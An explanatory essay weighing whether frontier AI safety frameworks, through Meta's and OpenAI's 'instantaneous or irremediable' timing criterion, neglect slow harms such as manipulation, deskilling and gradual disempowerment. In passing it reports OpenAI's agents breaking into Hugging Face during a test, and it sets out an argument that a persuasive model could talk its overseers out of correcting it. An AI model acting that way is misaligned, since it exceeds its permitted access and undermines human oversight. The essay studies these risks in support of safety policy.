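# Does Testing AI First for Fast, Irreversible Harms Neglect Slow, Cumulative Ones?

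## How developers choose which dangers to test for before release

The companies that build the most capable AI models, known as "frontier models", test each new one before releasing it to the public. Their strictest tests cover a few dangers: a model helping someone make a biological weapon, enabling a large cyberattack, or escaping human control. Meta and OpenAI have both published their criteria for choosing these dangers, and both require that the harm be either immediate or irreversible.

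Many of the harms that people fear from AI are slow and cumulative. They build up over months or years from many small effects, none of them severe alone, such as slight shifts in opinion or a skill falling out of use. Critics argue that tests designed around sudden disasters neglect these harms, which may become permanent before anyone has measured them. The developers' defenders reply that testing effort is scarce and belongs where nobody would get a second chance, while society can notice slow harms and correct them by other means. Judging between these positions requires knowing what the developers have written down. It also requires separating how fast a harm arrives from whether anyone can undo it, since the two are easy to confuse.

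### Frameworks, tests and thresholds

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe dangers it tests for and what it does when a model poses them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first policy appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 twelve had published theirs, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In California, Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

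Most frameworks center on conditional commitments. The developer defines a capability threshold in advance, a level of ability at which a model would make some disaster meaningfully more likely, and commits to particular safeguards if a model reaches it. The developer tests models before release to find out whether they have. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes this "if-then" structure in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) and values it mainly because it lets companies prepare for dangers that do not exist yet.

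OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, rates a model "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what the novice could do with the tools of 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. For biological weapons, testers ask the model about five stages: forming the idea, then acquiring, multiplying, formulating and releasing the agent. They also check whether the model can use relevant tools, for instance to order precursor materials online. They test a version that almost never refuses, on its most powerful settings, because a determined attacker might find a way round the refusals. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since better tools may later draw more out of it.

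The results go to an internal committee of safety leaders. If the model crosses the High threshold, the committee reviews the proposed safeguards and advises whether they reduce the danger enough for release. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers abilities that would create a new way to cause a disaster, such as enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel agent. OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of any model at that level, whether or not it plans to release the model.

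In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights (the learned numbers that make it up), and paused internal work with the model that did not meet the new security rules. It also paused two weeks of training and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). After more tests, OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level in *Path to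 Astra*, published on 1 September. Astra is the first model the company has put at that level.

### Why the list is short

Maintaining a threshold takes a lot of work. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers and backs them up with what it calls deep dives, which include laboratory studies in biology, assessments by outside evaluators, and sessions in which experts try to elicit dangerous behaviour from the model. New models now arrive more often, which leaves less time for this work. A bad result may also require a company to withhold a product or stop developing it, so companies are unlikely to set thresholds for every worry about AI.

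Developers have many dangers to choose from because people use general-purpose models for almost anything, whereas a nuclear power station has a known purpose. The Frontier Model Forum lists this breadth of use among the special difficulties of assessing AI risk. It proposes sorting risks by severity and scale so that companies can allocate resources in proportion to likelihood and impact. Governments sort risks similarly. The United Kingdom's National Risk Register, one of the Forum's examples, classes an event as "catastrophic" only if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage.

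In the first public version of its Frontier AI Framework, Meta (2025) said it wanted to concentrate on the most urgent catastrophes rather than spread its efforts over a wide range of theoretical ones. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It says it set a high bar so that the worst risks get the attention they warrant.

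Both companies add that they work on lesser dangers elsewhere. They have usage policies, train models to decline certain requests, and monitor each model's use and effects after release. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), for instance, describes automated systems that watch live traffic for unexpected problems. So a company may well study a harm that its framework leaves out. But the framework sets no capability threshold for such a harm, so it doesn't require the company to add safeguards or hold the model back, whatever the test scores.

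### Four slow harms

The dispute is mostly about four harms, each of which is easiest to grasp from an imagined case.

Manipulation means changing what people believe or do by bypassing their judgement. If millions of voters asked the same chatbot about an election and its answers leaned very slightly towards one party, no single answer would look like propaganda. Google DeepMind has a capability threshold for manipulation. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes it as covering models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, over the course of people's interactions with the model, with severe harm as the likely result.

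Shared knowledge erodes when people lose the facts they hold in common and the ways of checking them that they all trust. For example, the residents of a town used to read one newspaper's account of a council vote. Now each asks an AI system and gets a somewhat different summary. The newspaper loses readers and stops sending a reporter, so after a few years the AI systems have little reporting left to summarise.

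Deskilling happens when people lose an ability, or never acquire it, because a machine does the work. For example, trainee doctors who had only read scans with software marking the suspicious areas would do well until the software failed or a patient had a disease it could not detect.

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. A government that relies on taxes on wages has a practical reason to keep its workers healthy, educated and fairly content. If automated firms begin to supply most of its revenue, that reason weakens without anyone voting for the change.

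Any of these harms would be hard to date. A historian might be able to identify the decade when the town's residents stopped knowing what their council did, but probably not the day.

### Speed and reversibility

Speed of onset is the time between a cause and the harm people feel from it. A harm is irreversible if no feasible measure can repair it once it has happened. Fast and slow harms can each be reversible or irreversible. People easily confuse speed with irreversibility because the sudden disasters that come to mind first are also permanent, and because a slow change seems to leave plenty of time to turn back.

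| | Repairable | Irremediable |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | A cyberattack locks a hospital's booking system, and staff restore it from backups within days | Someone releases an engineered virus, and thousands of people die |
| **Slow** | An accountant's mental arithmetic fades over years of using a calculator, and a few weeks of practice bring it back | Parents stop teaching an unwritten language to their children, and eventually the last speaker dies |

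The language belongs in the bottom right-hand corner, the one that matters most for the dispute. The loss is not dramatic in any single year, and for decades the community could reverse it by teaching the children the language again. Eventually the remaining speakers are too few and too old to teach, and after that it makes no difference if parents change their minds. This is a point of no return, the level of accumulated harm beyond which stopping the cause no longer brings recovery. People may pass it without noticing, because that year looks much like the one before.

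The example also shows that reversibility depends on who has suffered the loss. An adult who has forgotten the language can relearn it from neighbours who speak it, but the community as a whole cannot recover it once no such neighbours are left. What is feasible can also change, since a good archive of recordings would make the loss somewhat more reversible. The example doesn't settle whether any of the four AI harms has a point of no return, which is a factual question about each one, but a slow start does not rule one out.

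### Where the timing criterion came from

Later documents took up the rule in Meta's framework of February 2025, which set out to consider only risks that met "all four criteria". First, there had to be a plausible causal pathway to the outcome, with at least one scenario along it that testers could simulate. Second, the outcome had to be catastrophic. Third, it had to be "net new", meaning that nobody could already bring it about at the same scale or cost with existing tools. Fourth, it had to be "instantaneous or irremediable" (called the timing criterion here). Meta explained this to mean that once the outcome occurs, its catastrophic impacts are "immediately felt, or inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures ...".

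Two months later OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which contains almost the same sentence and a footnote saying it was partly inspired by Meta's framework. OpenAI wrote "severe harms" where Meta had "catastrophic impacts", and made measurability a separate criterion, bringing its list to five. In June the Frontier Model Forum surveyed its members' practice and listed four features that make a risk suitable for a framework. One is "Velocity and Irreversibility", meaning that the impacts could be instantaneous, or potentially irreversible once triggered. The Forum says such risks usually give developers too little warning to react in time.

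| | Meta, February 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Frontier Model Forum, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pathway to harm** | Plausible, with a scenario that testers can simulate | Plausible | Credible, even if unlikely |
| **Measurement** | No separate criterion | Tests can closely track the potential for harm | No separate criterion |
| **Size of harm** | Catastrophic: large-scale, devastating, potentially irreversible | Severe: thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Severe harm to many people, or tens of billions of dollars of damage |
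| **Newness** | Net new | Net new, for example against the tools of 2021 | Heightened marginal risk |
| **Timing** | Instantaneous or irremediable | Instantaneous or irremediable | Velocity and irreversibility |
| **Resulting domains** | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; advanced autonomous behaviour |

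Marginal risk, the Forum's term in the row on newness, is the risk a model adds to what already exists. A chatbot that only repeats what a search engine would find adds very little marginal risk.

Meta and OpenAI require a danger to meet every criterion, so a harm that is plausible, enormous and entirely new is still excluded if it fails on timing. The Forum is less strict, calling frameworks "especially valuable" for risks that share its four features without making those features a formal test. Meta and OpenAI's timing criterion joins two properties with "or", so a risk needs only one of them. OpenAI relied on this when it gave AI self-improvement, the ability of a system to speed up AI research, its own category. The company described the risk as "potentially irremediable", a rapid and hard-to-track acceleration whose consequences might be severe and hard to predict, but did not argue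 that anyone would feel the harm at once.

OpenAI also keeps a list of "Research Categories" for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the five criteria. The list includes nuclear and radiological weapons, partly because the company cannot fully study them without classified information. In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion, previously a category, from the framework entirely. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigned it to usage rules and investigations of misuse. The company has since published a separate document on its legal duties, and harmful manipulation is one of the areas it covers (OpenAI, 2026).

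OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, now that its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. Meta had issued a second version of its own framework that April, renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. It keeps the four criteria and adds a third domain, loss of control, which it defines as humans losing, with no feasible way to regain, the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. In this domain Meta tests for the failure of particular controls, such as the ability to monitor a model while it runs. It does not try to list the harms that might follow or say when they would occur, because it thinks many of them are impossible to foresee. In a short note added below the four criteria, Meta concedes that some catastrophic harms may "unfold gradually or be partially remediable". It says these remain serious and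 that it deals with them through other processes, outside the framework.

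## The case that slow harms are neglected

Set out in steps, the critics' argument runs as follows:

1. Some slow harms end in a loss that nobody can reverse.
2. To prevent such a loss, people have to act before the point of no return.
3. Until then, the harm is neither sudden nor beyond repair.
4. Meta's and OpenAI's frameworks cover only harms that are immediate or irremediable.
5. So these frameworks require nothing while action would still work, and a slow harm qualifies only once it is too late.

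The first premise, a claim about how societies change, draws on theories such as Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating risks and Jan Kulveit's account of gradual disempowerment. The conclusion is easier to challenge, because the timing criterion describes the outcome a company fears, whatever the state of the world when it runs the test. Before any attack has happened, OpenAI checks whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because the deaths would be permanent. By the same logic, a slow harm could qualify today if it would eventually become permanent.

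The frameworks' wording allows for slow harms, so the argument that they are neglected has to rest on the difficulty of proving them irreversible. Deaths are clearly irreversible, but it is much harder to say when a country would permanently lose the ability to agree on facts, or whether such a point exists. If companies treat a harm as repairable until someone shows otherwise, slow harms may be left out of the frameworks for years.

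People who say that slow harms are neglected may mean that no test for them is required, that attention, staff and money go to sudden catastrophes instead, or that tests come only after the harm has set in. One of these can be true without the others, since a company may study a harm closely without setting a threshold for it.

Exclusion is the easiest to check because the frameworks are public. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they tend to cover only some kinds of risk, while experts worry about a wider range. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists each chose the three risks, out of 24, that most concerned them for the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, but disinformation and influence (22.1%) and the loss of a shared reality (21.6%) were close behind. The study is weaker support for the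 critics on deskilling, since overreliance on AI came eighth among these concerns and only twentieth when experts on each risk rated its severity.

*Sociopolitical Risks of AI* argues that existing safety work also misses damage to institutions. AI changes how hard it is to take part in politics and to persuade people, which may make institutions work less well. For example, if anyone can send a legislator a thousand well-written letters for free, the legislator may eventually stop treating letters as a sign of what voters think.

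### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

Critics often point to OpenAI's removal of persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework. The first version (OpenAI, December 2023) tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes so much human effort, such as a campaigner talking to one voter at a time, whereas a model could produce persuasion up to its own skill level at almost no cost. OpenAI therefore rated models by the kind of human persuasion they could match.

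| Level | What the model's content can do | OpenAI's reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Persuade as well as a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little effect |
| **Medium** | Match an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | It would help biased journalism, voter-turnout campaigns and scams |
| **High** | Match a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
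| **Critical** | Convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | It would be a powerful weapon for controlling states and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI promised to release a model only if it scored Medium or lower with safeguards in place, and to continue developing it only if it scored High or lower. It expected the graded scale to help it get ahead of growing threats. It also promised to keep looking for "unknown unknowns", meaning kinds of catastrophe it had not yet listed.

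Version 2 of the framework, in April 2025, dropped persuasion entirely, even as a research category. It also removed the Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI said had played no part in its working decisions. OpenAI explained the removal of persuasion in one paragraph. It mentioned its usage rules and investigations of misuse, and argued that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It was helping to steer C2PA, a body that sets standards for recording where digital media came from, and supporting bills on the same subject in Florida and California. It also said that the framework was for risks that met its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion did not meet it.

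OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion failed. It may have been timing, but it could also have been severity, because a manipulated election might fall well short of OpenAI's bar for severe harm.

In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported for Fortune that reactions to the change were divided. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI was just chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings, said it ignored context, since persuasion might be especially dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI, and under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies lowered the priority of a risk just as their systems were approaching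 it.

Others were less worried. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its usage rules, and noted that experts still disagreed about how persuasive AI was in politics. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked not to be named, thought terms of service were a reasonable way to handle disinformation. He said persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer danger than help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

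OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in its document on legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but treats it more lightly than cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. For those three, OpenAI estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and sets levels of capability. It sets no levels for manipulation, so it has not said how much manipulative ability would trigger a safeguard. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than tests beforehand.

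The episode is good evidence of exclusion, but persuasion as OpenAI defined it in 2023 was not really a slow harm. Its risk levels measured how convincing a model's content was, and a model at the Critical level could have done damage quickly. These levels would not have detected a chatbot whose answers leaned slightly towards one party for ten years.

### Could persuasion prevent its own correction?

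Zvi Mowshowitz gave a more detailed criticism in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, part of his newsletter on AI. He could find only one technical explanation for the removal, the timing criterion. He had attacked Meta for proposing that criterion, and now thought his attack had been partly unfair. He conceded that if society can deal with a harm after it starts and muddle through, that is a good reason to leave the harm out.

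Mowshowitz objects that harm from persuasion might not stay correctable. Even when a remedy exists, people have to notice the harm and want to undo it, and a sufficiently persuasive AI system could prevent both. People who talked to a model at the old Critical level might end up convinced that it was nowhere near that level, and the model might even convince other AI systems of this. Mowshowitz thinks the problem starts well below the Critical level. He argues that a company should track such abilities long before they become dangerous, because otherwise it may keep postponing the work until it is too late.

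This argument fits the timing criterion fairly well. OpenAI's test is whether there are "feasible measures" to repair the harm, and a measure is hardly feasible if a system has persuaded everyone in charge not to use it. Someone could accept the criterion and still restore persuasion to the list.

How widely the argument applies depends on how uniform the persuasion is, since one system, or several promoting the same views, would have to win over most of the people who might otherwise object. That seems less likely in a country where rival companies' models promote different views and some journalists and judges hardly use them. The argument also applies less well to other slow harms. For example, a doctor who can no longer read scans unaided may still want the skill back.

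### Why slow harms may come to light late

Slow harms may be noticed too late even if a model cannot talk people out of objecting, because no single answer looks harmful. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, so a tester who read it alone would approve it. Over many sessions, though, the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and offers more of them, until the user finds other explanations harder to consider.

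Li and colleagues argue that safety work underestimates harms that depend on a history of use because it concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They call this "trajectory neglect". They think such harms are harder to see partly because there is little to inspect. A tester can copy a dangerous answer and show it to a colleague, but a gradual loss of confidence leaves no such record. The cause is also hard to establish. If a user becomes lonelier, the assistant may have contributed, or the user may have turned to it because they were already lonely. Researchers also have to decide which outcome to measure, for how long and against what baseline, and an average may hide a group that is doing badly.

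These are reasons why evidence of slow harm would be scarce even if the harm were real, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that they are not evidence of the harm itself. They present their example as an illustration, do not assume that repeated use is harmful, and do not rank slow harms above existential ones. Their firmest claim is that a company cannot conclude that a model is safe for years of use just because testers found nothing unacceptable in a sample of its answers.

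Workers in at least one workplace seem to have recognized a slow harm late. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes "asymptomatic" harms, which cause no obvious trouble at first and later become chronic. Its participants included radiation oncologists and a physicist who worked with AI. In discussion, they recalled near-misses that they had never before connected with fading skills. This evidence is suggestive, but it relies on participants' own accounts, and some of them had found ways to maintain their skills.

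### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out other harms?

*Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. Critics made similar complaints in the autumn of 2026, after a researcher left Anthropic warning of human extinction. Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centres and military AI. Philip Ball wrote in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry has been free to set the terms of the debate. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, contrasted real safety concerns with unsubstantiated claims about extinction, as the institute's *Press* page records.

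Most of these writers argue for attention to present harms, which are not necessarily slow. For example, a military AI system that picks the wrong target does its damage at once. Still, if fear of catastrophe made people less concerned about other harms, slow harms would probably get less attention too.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 members of the public in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. One group read five news headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI threatening humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in a single newspaper style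 so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

The table shows how much the existential headlines changed these ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant (P below 0.05) after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

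| Rating | First measured | Repeated in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* (February) | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* (February) | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the last three rows would be negative. Only the May impact rating was negative, and it narrowly missed significance after correction (P = 0.051). The larger June study did not reproduce this result. Participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

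However, the experiments cannot show how laboratories spend their money. A participant can rate every harm on the list a ten, but a testing team has to divide limited working hours among them. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators under pressure from the pace of development and the soaring cost of computing, so a week of work on one danger may well mean a week less on another. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of public debate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but one that leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

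Mowshowitz accepts the finding and cites it in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* to reject the claim that attention to existential risk distracts from other harms. His complaint about persuasion therefore concerns exclusion and lateness, and it would stand even if that attention had crowded nothing out.

Staffing offers some evidence on whether slow harms are neglected. Anthropic's team studying AI's effects on society had nine members when The Verge profiled it in *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*. The article found no direct equivalent at OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic's other large competitors. Anthropic has since combined the team with its economists and the group that tests its models for extreme capabilities, and says it is expanding all three. Anthropic, at least, does not seem to be shrinking one kind of work to expand another.

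In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. More than 2,000 were about AI safety. Ten dealt with threats to people's thinking or mental health, including two about addiction and none about deskilling. Ten is very few, even though a keyword search may miss papers that use other terms and, as they acknowledge, deskilling gets considerable attention elsewhere in academia.

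It is less clear that papers about catastrophes took the place of the missing ones. The most common safety topics were false information, including models' factual errors, and discrimination and hate speech. Malicious uses, which include weapons and cyberattacks, were much less common. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons for this pattern, which they describe as largely their own perception. Companies work on what the law requires and what makes customers trust a product. Researchers prefer problems they can identify in a piece of text and make quick progress on, and universities tend to follow the industry's lead. A toxic sentence is easy to collect and label, whereas measuring the loss of a skill may require following the same person across many conversations.

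## The case for testing fast and irremediable harms first

Meta and OpenAI each define the timing criterion in a single sentence, so most of the case for it comes from remarks scattered across their documents and other people's. The criterion also has some support from people who distrust the companies. Zach Stein-Perlman, who calls OpenAI very untrustworthy on AI safety, wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), his review of the framework's second version, that dropping persuasion "seems right to me". He was somewhat worried about models that manipulate or deceive, but less so about models changing people's views, which had been OpenAI's focus. He gave no reasons, so his remark shows only that a harsh critic of OpenAI can agree with it on this point.

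### Harms that leave no time to react

Developers usually learn about a product's dangers by watching people use it. OpenAI says that past releases are an important source of information about existing risks, but that a new kind of severe harm may call for significant safeguards before it occurs. Google DeepMind limits *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) to severe risks on the grounds that developers cannot wait for such harms to happen before deciding how to prevent them.

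The reasoning is clearest for an engineered virus. A company that discovers its chatbot helped someone make one can switch off the chatbot, but the virus will go on spreading. OpenAI thinks that a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones could kill millions of people, and that society has few defences against it. The developer's best chance to prevent this is before anyone outside the company can use the model. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends preventive measures for such risks, which in some cases include limits on releasing a model or developing it further.

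It is less certain that sudden harms come without warning. Stein-Perlman considers the misuse of models for weapons and cyberattacks relatively low-stakes as long as the company runs the model on its own servers, because it can then withdraw a model that people are clearly misusing. He thinks small-scale misuse will probably happen first and attract notice. Something similar happened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents, rather than malicious users, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI then began rewriting its safety rules, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The break-in was serious but far from catastrophic, and it left OpenAI time to change course.

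But nobody can count on such a warning. The first AI-assisted biological attack might also be the worst, and a company that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw the model. The argument for acting before release is strong, at least for biological weapons.

### Learning from use

The developers also need a reason to treat slow harms differently, and the obvious one is that waiting does less harm. When a company learns from use, people suffer the harm done before it responds, plus any that continues afterwards. In an epidemic, both could be enormous. If a chatbot makes students slightly worse at writing, a year's delay means a year of slightly worse writing, and practice may restore much of what they lost.

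In return, the company gets better evidence, because a year after release it can study students who have used the chatbot, whereas before release it can only guess how they will use it. The Forum warns developers against speculating too much about dangers with no historical precedent. It says some developers look for unfamiliar risks by studying how people use released models, and that its four features can help decide whether such a risk belongs in a framework. OpenAI says it continues to study how its models affect people's emotional well-being, which would be difficult without users.

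Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally for patience in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and to build resilience, a society's ability to withstand damage and recover from it. They argue that drastic interventions based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make things much worse. In slides with the same title, Narayanan predicts that AI's transformative effects will unfold over decades. If so, schools and hospitals should have time to notice that people are losing skills and to change how they use AI.

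But Narayanan and Kapoor support only half of the developers' case. They recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks as well, so they give little support to relying on strict tests before release. Their argument also does not require governments to leave slower harms alone. In a Jotwell review, a legal scholar points out that the argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as misinformation, deepfakes and the loss of jobs.

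Change may also speed up. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually "at first" but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. One of OpenAI's thresholds shows how observation can lag behind accelerating change. A model counts as Critical for self-improvement if it lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. Mowshowitz calculated that OpenAI would go through at least three more generations, and probably four, before it could confirm that it had crossed the threshold. He had heard that this measure was only a backstop. OpenAI also treats the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher as an earlier warning sign.

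Most slow harms probably wouldn't accelerate like that. A more common problem is that waiting does little damage only if people can still repair the loss when they discover it. If a harm has a point of no return, the largest part of the damage may come after the company responds. The developers' argument therefore assumes that somebody will notice slow harms and correct them in time, which depends on how societies behave as well as on the AI models.

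### What a test of a model can show

In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI argues that "system level mitigations", such as monitoring after release, suit many manipulation risks better than tests before release. OpenAI is most clearly referring to influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion.

Suppose someone asks a model for two hundred short posts praising a candidate, each in a different voice. A campaign volunteer might want to offer them to supporters as suggestions, while a foreign agency might want to publish them from fake accounts. The posts could be identical, so OpenAI could not distinguish the two uses by testing the model's writing. After release, it can use automated detection and human reviewers to look for suspicious patterns of use and investigate the accounts involved.

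Deskilling also depends on much more than the model. One school might use a tutoring product that makes students attempt an essay before it comments, and another might let students use the same model to write the essay. The model would score the same on any pre-release test, but the students would probably learn different amounts.

However, biological attacks also depend on many things outside the model, including laboratories, materials and skilled people. Meta acknowledges that the path to a catastrophe is often extremely complex and involves many such factors, but it still tests for these dangers by simulating parts of the attack. Testers can plausibly simulate one attacker's project in a few weeks, but not ten years of a country's politics, so OpenAI's argument is fairly convincing for effects that emerge from the behaviour of whole societies.

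OpenAI's argument for monitoring is less convincing where the cause lies in the model itself. If a chatbot's answers lean slightly towards one party, testers could measure the lean before release, even if they could not predict its effect on elections. Monitoring for misuse might miss it, because no user has broken a rule. A company's records also might not show whether a student who gets essays from a chatbot can still write one unaided. Monitoring of the kind OpenAI describes therefore suits influence operations much better than the slow harms that worry the critics. OpenAI's claim also covers only "many" of the risks of manipulation, which leaves room for some tests before release.

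### Rules that can stop a release

A framework can require a company to hold back a product it has spent a lot of money building. Managers will want to know exactly what triggered the rule, and if the answer is vague, they can easily decide that the rule does not apply. Meta says it chose its four criteria to make the framework "implementable" and to base decisions on evidence.

Meta's tests for cyberattacks use a measurable trigger. Testers first give the model simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which it must find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a weakly defended system. They calculate how likely the model is to succeed at least once in ten attempts. If the figure is below 75% in every category of challenge, Meta rates the cyber risk as moderate or lower and need not test further. If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it as high-risk and does not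 deploy it until testers have tried harder challenges, such as breaking into a realistic company network from start to finish without setting off an alarm.

An equivalent rule for the erosion of shared knowledge would be very hard to write. A company could promise to withhold any model that would seriously damage a country's ability to agree on facts, but nobody knows what test score would show this. The company would probably ignore the promise or interpret it loosely, and staff might then take the other rules less seriously. Stein-Perlman thinks something like this happened to OpenAI's earlier promise to look for "unknown unknowns". He was glad OpenAI dropped it, because he thought it never made sense and OpenAI had ignored it. Fortune found that several commentators welcomed the new version's clearer risk categories.

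The Forum argues that precise thresholds also help companies time their spending on safeguards, so that they neither invest too early nor delay when a danger is close. Obeying the thresholds can be a burden, however. The results for Astra led OpenAI to pause some of its work, and Constantin reported that the company's new monitoring requires about 20% more computing.

Still, the existing rules are less precise than this argument suggests. Stein-Perlman points out that OpenAI does not specify whether a model must help every novice or only one in ten thousand to reach its High threshold for biological weapons. Once a model crosses that threshold, OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard he thinks could fit any level of danger. A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career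 engineer as an assistant. This description is useful but leaves a lot to judgement.

Companies can also make a danger easier to measure by working on it. OpenAI could have kept persuasion as a research category to do this. Google DeepMind has set a threshold for manipulation, and Meta tests for loss of control without having to predict the eventual harm.

The need for a measurable trigger is a reason to require that harms be measurable, which OpenAI already lists as a separate criterion. It supports the timing criterion only to the extent that slow harms are harder to measure than fast ones. They often are, but the timing criterion would still exclude a slow harm that testers could measure well.

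### A division of labour

Finally, the developers argue that leaving a harm out of the framework does not mean ignoring it. Meta's 2026 note on harms that "unfold gradually" refers to catastrophic ones, so Meta does not treat slow harms as minor. Meta assigns these harms to "other safety and integrity processes". To address persuasion, OpenAI's other processes include limits on political campaigning and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In its *Public policy agenda* of June 2026, OpenAI put education, workforce changes and deepfakes under "AI resilience", separately from frontier model safety.

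The Forum notes that nuclear energy and finance similarly distinguish manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions. It adds that countries generally agree on the gravest dangers, whereas views of other AI risks may vary between cultures. This difference in agreement seems especially important for persuasion. Almost everyone opposes helping a terrorist make a virus, but many people would object if a company held back a model because its executives thought it was changing voters' minds in the wrong direction. Legislatures and courts have a better claim than companies to make some of these decisions.

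Testers can reasonably leave slow AI harms to other processes only if someone is actually running them, just as a fire brigade can leave drinking water alone only if the town has a water inspector. Those processes have to cover the right effects, and the people who run them need the power to change or withdraw a product.

Meta has a process that might meet these conditions. Before every new launch, it conducts a risk review to check that the safeguards are in place. But in its note on gradual harms, Meta does not name this review or any other process, or explain what finding would delay a launch. It says only that final deployment decisions "may" take account of factors outside the framework. Meta is much firmer about a model that could substantially contribute to a biological attack, which it will deploy only after validating safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

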